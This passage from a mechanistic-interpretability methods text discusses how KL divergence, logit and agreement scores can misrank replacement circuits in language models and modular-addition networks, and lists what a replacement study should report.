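Most researchers who study language models can't use such proofs, so they rely on interventions. Typically, they keep one circuit, replace the activations in the rest of the model, and measure how much the output changes. Geng and colleagues tested whether this measurement can identify the better of two circuits of equal size. They used four automated methods to find circuits for four language tasks, such as predicting a name or the letters of an acronym. For each circuit, they replaced the activations outside it with ones from a different prompt and computed the KL divergence from the full model's output. They then measured how well the circuit reproduced the model's answers on new prompts.

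KL divergence gave the better score to the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method that found the circuits. Two other scores, based on differences in logits and in probabilities, had similar error rates. In these reversals, the circuit with the better score was worse by only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average. With 100 test prompts per task, that is about one or two prompts, so some reversals may be sampling noise.

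Noise can't explain the largest failures, which occurred when Geng and colleagues set the other activations to zero. They used a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a year so that it is later than a given one, and compared circuits made by swapping parts in and out of a known circuit. The worse circuit got the better score in 53.4% of pairs, and it gave valid answers 25.5 percentage points less often on average.

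Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the replaced activations, which give the circuit inputs it wouldn't normally receive. They chose 100 clear reversals and restored some of the original activations outside the circuits. In 96 cases, the better circuit then had the lower KL divergence. They tried up to 50 restorations per case, which made success more likely, but they counted only restorations that also worked on held-out prompts.

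The percentages don't apply to modular addition, because researchers can test all 12,769 input pairs without sampling noise, and a well-fitted wave gives the rest of the network nearly its normal input. The warning about zeroing still applies, since zeroing also affects the baseline for loss recovered.

KL divergence and answer agreement can rank two replacements in opposite orders in modular addition too. Suppose the original network is almost certain of the right answer on every pair. Replacement A lowers that probability to 95% everywhere, so its divergence is 0.051 and its agreement is 100%. Replacement B matches the original exactly except on 64 pairs, where it gives a wrong answer and assigns the right one a probability of e⁻⁵. Its divergence is lower, at 0.025, but its agreement is also lower, at 99.5%.

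Which measure is better depends on what the explanation claims. Agreement is the natural measure if the claim is only that waves produce a network's answers, but the logits also have to match if the claim is that waves account for everything the network computes. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, reach a similar conclusion about explanations of which inputs mattered to a model's decision. They prove that three common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and argue that researchers need to justify their choice of test.

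### What should a replacement study report?

Barez and colleagues recommend testing several random seeds, comparing the results with those for random components of the same size, and describing the cases that an explanation doesn't cover. For replacements in modular addition networks, a useful report would include:

- the parts replaced, the parts left as learned, and how many fitted numbers remain
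- the original, replacement and baseline losses in 64-bit arithmetic, with training and held-out pairs separate
- agreement with the original network's answers, with a separate figure for its mistakes
- the fraction of variance explained in the logits before and after fitting a single scale, and the largest error in any logit
- the smallest margin and the pairs with the worst results
- the same measurements for randomly chosen frequencies
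- results for every trained network, including those that don't fit the explanation
- an accuracy bound and the cost of computing it, if the explanation is precise enough to give one
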